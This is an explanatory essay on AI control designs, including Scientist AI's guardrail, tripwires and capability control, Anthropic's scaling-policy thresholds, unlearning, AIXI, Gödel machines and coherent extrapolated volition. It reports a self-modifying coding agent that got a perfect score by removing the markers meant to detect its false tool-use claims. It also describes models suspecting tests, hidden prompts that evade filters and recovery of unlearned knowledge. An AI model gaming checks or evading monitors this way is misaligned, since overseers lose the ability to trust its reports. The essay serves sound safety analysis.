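Scientist AI is the most detailed recent attempt at an oracle that doesn't try to influence its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe earlier oracle work as trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want instead "to train the AI within the box", so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. (The difference from the counterfactual oracle is smaller, since that design also changes what the AI is rewarded for, but Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed an AI that would escape if it paid to.)

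The system first converts its training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source made a claim on a particular date. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data record only that the website said so. When asked whether the claim is true, the system should give a probability close to zero.

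Separating the two lets a user ask what is true instead of what people would say. During training, whenever someone has claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the meaning of such statements because one fact can explain many reports. Suppose a compound has a 10% chance of being toxic before any tests, and a laboratory would report it as toxic 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Three independent reports of toxicity raise the probability to about 91%. If two of the laboratories copied the third, the probability is only about 33%, so the answer depends heavily on records of who said what, and when.

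The Predictor is a neural network trained to estimate such probabilities for any statement that can be put clearly into words. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions and the data by the rules of probability. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

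Training must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. The data stay fixed during training, and developers may not choose between saved versions by how well they worked in use. Developers can add later events to the data for a future training run, as ordinary records. Training a chatbot to please human raters, by contrast, rewards it for its effect on people. The Predictor may still *forecast* the effects of its own answers. For the fictional company, it could predict that publishing a forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, and that only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. If several forecasts would come true, as with the bank, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

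Bengio and colleagues express this requirement as a symmetry. For example, a counter might start at 0 and move up or down one step at a time, partly influenced by the Predictor's published forecasts. If nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, swapping the two directions should not change the Predictor's behaviour. A Predictor that pushes the counter towards +5 on one side of 0 must then push it equally towards −5 on the other, so it can't steer the counter to +5 from every position. It could still steer the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but admit that this is hard to check from outside.

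### The guardrail and the bound

Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate the probability, p, of some specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two estimates using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise p from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. If releasing another answer would raise p from 0.1% to 0.11%, they would rise by about 0.1. With a limit of 0.5 on the increase, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second.

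Small increases can add up, though. If each of 50 answers raised the log-odds by as much as the second one did, and the effects added, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to more than 10%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that a perfect Predictor's answers, taken together, stay below a separate limit for the whole period of use.

A real Predictor will be imperfect, and the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm beyond that overall limit. The theorem is

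P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long, so the result depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users through 100 crucial messages to each, so its guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the harm and so does not favor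 dangerous Predictors.

The example assumes independent errors, although the theorem doesn't, and a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that wrongly classed slow emotional manipulation as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if training hardly penalises the harmful errors. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

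The theorem also doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, harm caused by ordinary ignorance, or interactions between several Predictors. It doesn't establish whether developers have specified the right harm. The paper gives requirements for the first stage, which sorts the training data into facts and claims, but no finished algorithm. Developers couldn't simply adapt an existing language model, because the design requires a Predictor trained only on the converted data.

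Bengio and colleagues expect developers to build agents around Scientist AI's Predictor, so their proposal doesn't depend on people being content with a tool. They want the agent's goals and plans to be in separate code that people can inspect. The Predictor would then check the agent's proposed actions.

### Can a separate checker work?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that checkers of this kind have limits that better engineering can't remove. A message can be hidden quickly in a *time-lock puzzle*, but recovering it takes a set amount of computation. If a prompt contains harmful instructions hidden this way, a model with enough time can recover and follow them, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They proved that, if such puzzles are secure, there are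 models that no such filter can protect.

They also proved that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. They apply both results to the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, arguing that a guardrail weaker than the agent it checks may miss harmful prompts, and that even a stronger one may miss harmful outputs. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail is just as capable.

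Bengio and colleagues don't cite these theorems in their 2026 paper. Their guardrail can refuse when it is unsure, but to stop hidden prompts it would also have to refuse the innocent prompts that look the same. A better reply is that the theorems show only that some models defeat every filter, and the models in the proofs are contrived. Ball and colleagues accept this last point, but answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. One reason to still use the agent is that judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, although the theorem about outputs shows that this isn't always so.

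Lu and Bengio expect less from the guardrail and treat Scientist AI as one layer among several, along with limits on an agent's tools and permissions, independent checks and monitoring. If an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that it would fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Depending on these estimates, the system could install the patch, ask for more checks or wait for a person to approve it.

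## How did tripwires and capability control enter safety policy?

Boxing is one of four methods that Bostrom grouped under *capability control* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control limits what an AI can do, so that its goals matter less. The alternative, *motivation selection*, means trying to give the AI goals that suit people. Bostrom thought developers would have to apply either kind of method before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to restrain. The legal scholar John Danaher summarised Bostrom's list that year for IEET, a technology think tank.

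| Method | How it works | Weak point, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Developers cut most of the AI's physical and information links to the world | The AI may manipulate its guards, or find a gap such as radio waves from its own circuits |
| Incentive methods | Developers arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals | The AI may not trust people to keep rewarding it, and people may misjudge its work |
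| Stunting | Developers give the AI slow hardware, little memory or limited data | Too much makes the AI useless, and too little lets it overcome the handicap |
| Tripwires | Developers watch for danger signs and shut the project down if one appears | The AI may evade them, and impatient developers may undermine them |

Bostrom's most detailed incentive method rewards the AI with tokens, which are secret numbers that its designers generate beforehand and destroy if it tries to steal them. Each token is worth 99% of all the reward still available, so out of 100 units, the first is worth 99 and all the later ones together are worth 1. If cheating carries a 2% risk of losing the first token and cooperating carries a 1% risk, cheating lowers the expected reward from that token by 0.99 units. The AI has little to gain in return, because the later tokens total only 1 unit and it can expect to get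 most of that by cooperating. This makes cooperation the better choice only if the AI wants nothing but tokens, and giving it that goal is itself a problem of motivation selection.

Another incentive method, *anthropic capture*, relies on an AI behaving well because it thinks it may be living in a simulation and the simulators might reward it. (The name refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world, not to the company Anthropic.) Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2020) include the idea in a wiki entry on capability control, but no AI company has adopted it. Developers now treat a similar effect as a nuisance, because language models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only for that reason, the result is poor evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its risk assessment the possibility that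 models suspect a test more often than the company believes.

Bostrom described three kinds of tripwire. A behavioural tripwire detects the AI's attempts to leave the box. An ability tripwire tests the AI regularly and goes off if the AI gains a new skill, improves unusually fast or comes close to a set level of ability. A content tripwire monitors the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its goals.

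### Tripwires in computer security

Security engineers already had tools called tripwires. In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a program that alerts an administrator if someone has altered a computer's files.

1. While the machine is still clean, the program calculates a hash of each important file and stores the hashes, ideally somewhere an intruder can't change them.
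2. Later it recalculates the hashes and lists every file that has appeared, disappeared or changed.

If an intruder replaces the login program with a doctored copy, the file's hash changes. But ordinary updates also change files, and an administrator who gets a long list of changes every morning may stop reading it. Kim and Spafford therefore let users specify which changes to ignore.

Tripwire reports a change and leaves the response to a person, whereas StackGuard, which Crispin Cowan and colleagues published in 1998, responds by itself. Many attacks then sent a program more text than it had room for, and the excess overwrote the memory address the program would go to next. StackGuard puts a secret number just before that address, so text that overflows into the address also changes the number. The program checks the number and halts if it is wrong. An attacker guessing a random 32-bit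 number succeeds about once in 4 billion attempts.

Decoys are another kind of alarm. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a 75-cent error in the accounts and found an intruder. He later planted long, fake files about missile defence, which kept the intruder connected while telephone engineers traced the call to West Germany. In 2013 Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed storing 19 false passwords with each real one. A thief who steals the list and picks at random has a 95% chance of choosing a false password, which sets off an alarm when used to log in. Decoys cause few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them.

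The designers of these alarms knew exactly what should set them off, such as a changed file, a changed number or the use of a decoy password. But an AI developer setting a tripwire for ability has to decide how much ability is too much and find a way to measure it.

### If-then commitments

AI companies began to publish such levels in 2023. That September, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general description of such policies the same month. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI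 would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower.

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to make "if-then commitments". Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AIs in 2012, explained how these work in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

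At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gave companies a way to show compliance with the EU's AI law. It asks developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI regards the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

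### One threshold, from test to response

The most closely watched threshold of late 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

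A dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its "effective" computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

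If computing power only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would ordinarily take three years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the speed with the same experiments takes about nine times as much labour. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

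The acceleration was hard to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

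METR also spent 11 weeks on a broader investigation, including interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra read the published part and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

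On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Using expectations is reasonable because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But, as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, so readers can't judge the forecast.

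The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining its internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes put together;
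- publish reports on this work, which at least one independent expert reviews.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already achieved a version of the fourth item in October, limited to chemical and biological weapons.

None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop, whereas Bostrom's ability tripwire would have shut the project down. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

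Anthropic slowed down somewhat at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

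The policy's list of planned responses does not include this 14-day waiting period, which critics consider far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days.

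### Thresholds that companies reached, changed or dropped

Thresholds for weapons have had more definite effects. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter protections in its policy, including filters that block dangerous answers. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent. Neither company waited for proof that its model was dangerous, so both acted early enough for the threshold to be useful.

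Eight days before releasing Opus 4, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of users, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but the timing recalls Bostrom's worry that developers would undermine a tripwire when it got in their way.

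The policy's own change log records several other revisions:

- In October 2024, a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help became a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but no automatic protections. Anthropic had decided that the original level of ability didn't justify them.
- In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two and added one for weapons development by states. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed them.
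- In July 2026, it specified that the research threshold would not apply if AI was merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. If human researchers were running out of ideas and AI kept overall progress constant, the threshold would not be met, even if AI did most of the work.

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, had raised the same problem with boxing, stunting and tripwires, which is that an uncontrolled AI may overtake a controlled one. The argument is reasonable, but any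 company in a race can use it, and the earlier promise was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors.

OpenAI also dropped a threshold in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks and left it to its usage rules and other policies. Some such revisions are inevitable, since companies wrote the first thresholds before they had models to test them on. But the companies are revising rules that bind only themselves, and outsiders often can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or avoids a burden.

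### Removing dangerous knowledge

Few developers want to handicap their models in general, as Bostrom's stunting would, but many are interested in a narrower form that keeps particular knowledge out of a model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text, while others got text from which the researchers had removed documents that might help someone make biological weapons. The researchers used a list of technical terms to find suspicious documents and a small language model to check them.

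Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand.

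Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in a prompt, so it offers less protection if a model can search the internet. Limiting an AI's data may also fail because, as Bostrom argued, a capable enough AI might infer the missing facts from the rest. The experiment can't settle whether he was right because its models were too small.

*Unlearning* means trying to remove knowledge from a model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, largely for privacy, so that a system could forget a person's data without its owner retraining it from scratch. In 2024 a large group of researchers applied the idea to knowledge that could help people make weapons. They wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge and developed a method that changes a model's weights so that only dangerous text scrambles its internal signals. Later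 that year Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities by training such a model on 10 unrelated examples, so the method had apparently hidden the knowledge without deleting it.

### Limiting the pace by law

US lawmakers are considering a limit on how fast AI abilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

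The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what companies put into developing frontier models. The government could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei, whose company the law would restrict, also wants legislation that sets speed limits.

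METR's findings suggest that such limits would be hard to enforce. Suppose the law allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the earlier pace. METR's estimates for Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so the company and the regulator could disagree about whether it had exceeded the limit. Computing power is easier to measure, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. A cap on computing power would therefore have to be tight enough to offset gains from elsewhere.

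The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. At twice the earlier pace, AI would make three years' worth of progress in that time.

### Did Bostrom's terms cause these practices?

Most of the direct evidence points to other origins. In its first policy, Anthropic said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels, the scale that US laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Version 3.4 of the policy mentions neither Bostrom nor tripwires. Engineers and regulators also used thresholds with fixed responses long before 2014. US stock exchanges, for example, have had rules since the late 1980s for halting trading after a steep fall. A 7% drop in the S&P 500 now usually halts trading for 15 minutes.

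There are some signs of influence. In his November essay, Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he co-wrote that year. The paper recommended "trip wires", weaknesses that developers leave in a system on purpose. A well-behaved AI would ignore them, and developers would stop any AI that exploited one. The paper cites Bostrom's book for the danger of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, not for trip wires. In 2024 Karnofsky used "tripwire capabilities" for the abilities that should trigger an if-then commitment. GovAI, which has studied company frameworks closely, began as part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

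Several people behind the frameworks therefore knew the literature that Bostrom helped to create, and his book probably helped convince some of them that AI might need limits of this kind. This doesn't show that they got the design from him, and the biosafety levels are a better-documented source for it. His account of ability tripwires called for regular tests and a shutdown near some threshold, but left out the hardest part, which is how to choose the threshold. Anthropic was still rewriting its own threshold in July 2026 because it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

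## Which designs stalled, and what stopped them?

Some designs stalled for reasons that are easy to state. A proof ruled out black-box obfuscation for programs in general, no known physical process can perform hypercomputation, and no AI company adopted anthropic capture. The reasons are harder to identify for five designs that people worked on for years or decades: a publishing system, two ideal agents, a goal for a superintelligence and an off switch.

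### Xanadu

Ted Nelson began Project Xanadu in 1960, while he was at Harvard, and later coined the word "hypertext" for writing that readers could explore along links in any order. He wanted a worldwide electronic library. The project's list of aims eventually grew to 17, and three of them set it apart from what came later:

- Readers can see and follow every link from both ends.
- An author can quote by *transclusion*, which displays a passage from the original document without making a separate copy.
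- Authors can charge for any part of their work that someone reads, including a part that another document transcludes.

If a 2,000-word essay transcluded 200 words from a book, and both authors charged the same rate per word, the book's author would get a tenth of each reader's payment without having to negotiate over the quotation.

A programmer completed the first demonstration in 1972 on a rented computer, and Nelson soon ran out of money. In 1979 he gathered a new group, two of whom invented an addressing scheme that could point to any stretch of text in any document. The software company Autodesk later paid for several years of work, during which the team produced a version in the C programming language that ran, though not as they wanted. Newly hired programmers then insisted on rewriting it in another language, which split the group and made Autodesk's deadline impossible to meet.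 Autodesk dropped the project in August 1992.

By then Tim Berners-Lee had released the World Wide Web. A web link is an address written into the page that contains it. The owner of the other page doesn't have to agree to the link or know about it, but the link breaks if that page moves. A two-way link requires someone to keep a record of both ends and update it whenever either document changes. Royalties also require every server to identify its readers and agree on a way to charge them. The web had neither two-way links nor royalties, so anyone could add a server without permission. That probably explains much of the web's growth, although quarrels and missed deadlines also left Xanadu without a product to compete with it.

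Nelson released the source code in 1998, and a working demonstration appeared on the web in 2014, 54 years after he started. He never accepted the web as a substitute. The project's mission statement fairly describes the web as having "one-way ever-breaking links and no management of version or contents". Parts of his design work on a smaller scale. Wikipedia lists the pages that link to any article, keeps old versions and transcludes text from one page into another. All of this is much easier when one organisation runs the whole site. Payment has taken longer. The web's protocol has reserved a code for "payment required" since the 1990s, but sites hardly used it until 2025, when the internet company Cloudflare began testing it as a way to charge AI companies for collecting pages.

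### AIXI

AIXI is a formula for an ideal agent that would learn to do well in any world a computer program could simulate. Hutter derived it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act if it knows the probabilities of different outcomes, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when they are unknown.

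The agent and its world take turns. At step k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the world returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where m is the last step, and the parentheses after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that would produce the agent's past observations and rewards, along with the imagined future ones, if the agent took these actions. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. In words, AIXI considers every program that might be running its world, trusts the short ones most, and picks the action with the highest average total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later.

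Suppose that one step remains and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times as much weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, pressing a left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing a right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left button gives nothing and the right gives 10. The left button is worth 0.89 on average and the right 1.11, so AIXI presses the right one, even though it will probably get nothing.

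The real AIXI formula covers infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing an answer, and because of the halting problem, no program can always identify which ones. Hutter called this the model's major drawback. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm, and as limit-computable. An answer is limit-computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on it, even if the program can't determine when that has happened. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI itself is not limit-computable, but that an agent as close to optimal as one likes can be.

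Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and almost nothing useful fits in 100 bits. Around 2010 Joel Veness and colleagues made a much cruder approximation that ran on ordinary computers. They replaced the set of all programs with a small family of prediction rules, and replaced complete planning with random samples of possible futures. Their agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man, but today's large AI models were not developed from this work.

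AIXI has been more useful to theorists. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter used the same weights to define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable worlds. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's boxed agent, designed to have nothing to gain outside its room, also reasons over a huge class of possible worlds. Safety researchers have also learned from AIXI's flaws. The formula places the agent outside the world it predicts. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, none of which can contain it, so it can't properly represent that dropping an anvil on its computer would destroy it. Real AI systems run on hardware they can affect, and researchers still have no complete theory of how such an agent should reason.

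Hutter defends AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem because it could learn any task that can be learned. His later work with Leike limits this claim. AIXI's initial beliefs depend on the language used to measure program length, and an unlucky choice of language can leave it convinced that any departure from one fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. It then never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

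### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that improves itself only when it can prove that the improvement is real. *Gödel Machines* takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with some ordinary method for solving problems, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal.
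2. While it works, a second part of the program, the proof searcher, systematically tries out possible proofs.
3. If the searcher proves that switching to some new code now would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search, the machine switches.

The machine compares each rewrite with continuing to search, so it never makes a small improvement when its axioms imply that waiting for a bigger one is worth more. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007) that a rewrite may even delete the proof searcher.

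Hardly any interesting improvement has such a proof. Suppose the machine is a language model that writes software, and the rewrite gives it a tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the model in another. A proof would have to show how billions of trained weights will respond to the tool on tasks nobody has seen yet, and no one knows axioms from which that follows. Searching for the proof was a second obstacle in 2003. The search looks less hopeless now that AI systems write long formal proofs, but a better prover would still lack the axioms it needs.

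Another difficulty is that, as Gödel proved, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A machine handing over to a successor that uses the same axioms therefore can't prove, in general, that whatever the successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and found only partial ways around it.

Schmidhuber's defence, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, is that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either". That is correct about provable improvements, but engineers improve programs every day by trying changes they can't prove will help and measuring the result.

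Zhang and colleagues automated that process. Their machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

- It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those that score well and have few "children".
- The chosen agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
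- The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code it joins the archive, even if its score is poor.

The archive matters because a change that doesn't help at first may make a later one possible. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long texts and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions. The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues either removed the archive or prevented the agent that made the changes from being changed itself.

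The machine improved only the software around a language model. The model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed, whereas Schmidhuber's design could rewrite "any part of its own code". The machine also lost the guarantee that came from requiring a proof before each rewrite. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. Requiring a proof that each rewrite served the real goal would have ruled out that change.

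Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise from a whole branch of its family tree. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that if someone could reliably give a superintelligent AI any goal, the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were.

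Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he has good reasons, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, Yudkowsky would leave it out of Fred's volition.

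The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition in this way and act only where the results agree, or "cohere". It would consider how strongly people feel as well as how many agree, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky named three things that make extrapolation less trustworthy: *spread* (the result is unpredictable), *muddle* (the person's wishes contradict each other) and *distance* (the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now). He gave no way to calculate any of them, and described the central computation only as "something complicated".

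An engineer writing that computation would need a way to tell whether it worked. The diamond case is easy to check because Fred can open the boxes. For larger questions, there is nothing to compare the answer with. Yudkowsky himself noted that calling a program a volition extrapolator doesn't make it one, since someone could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

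Asking people whether they approve of the answer doesn't work either. Yudkowsky thought that even a very good future would contain something to horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. So horror isn't evidence of failure, and approval may only show that the program has copied present-day prejudices. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanatory article, gives the example of ancient Greeks building such an AI. If they had checked its answer first, they might have rejected it for not including enough glorious deaths in battle, but without that check, a programming error could have destroyed their world.

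Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only "go" or "stop". If that outcome was shocking, the judge would still have to work out whether the cause was people growing wiser or a bug in the program.

If people's extrapolated wishes didn't agree on anything, that might seem to count against the proposal. Arbital says that in that case the programmers probably chose a bad method of extrapolation and should rethink it. That may be right, but it means no failed attempt would count as evidence against the idea itself, only against the method used. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen methods until one passes, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

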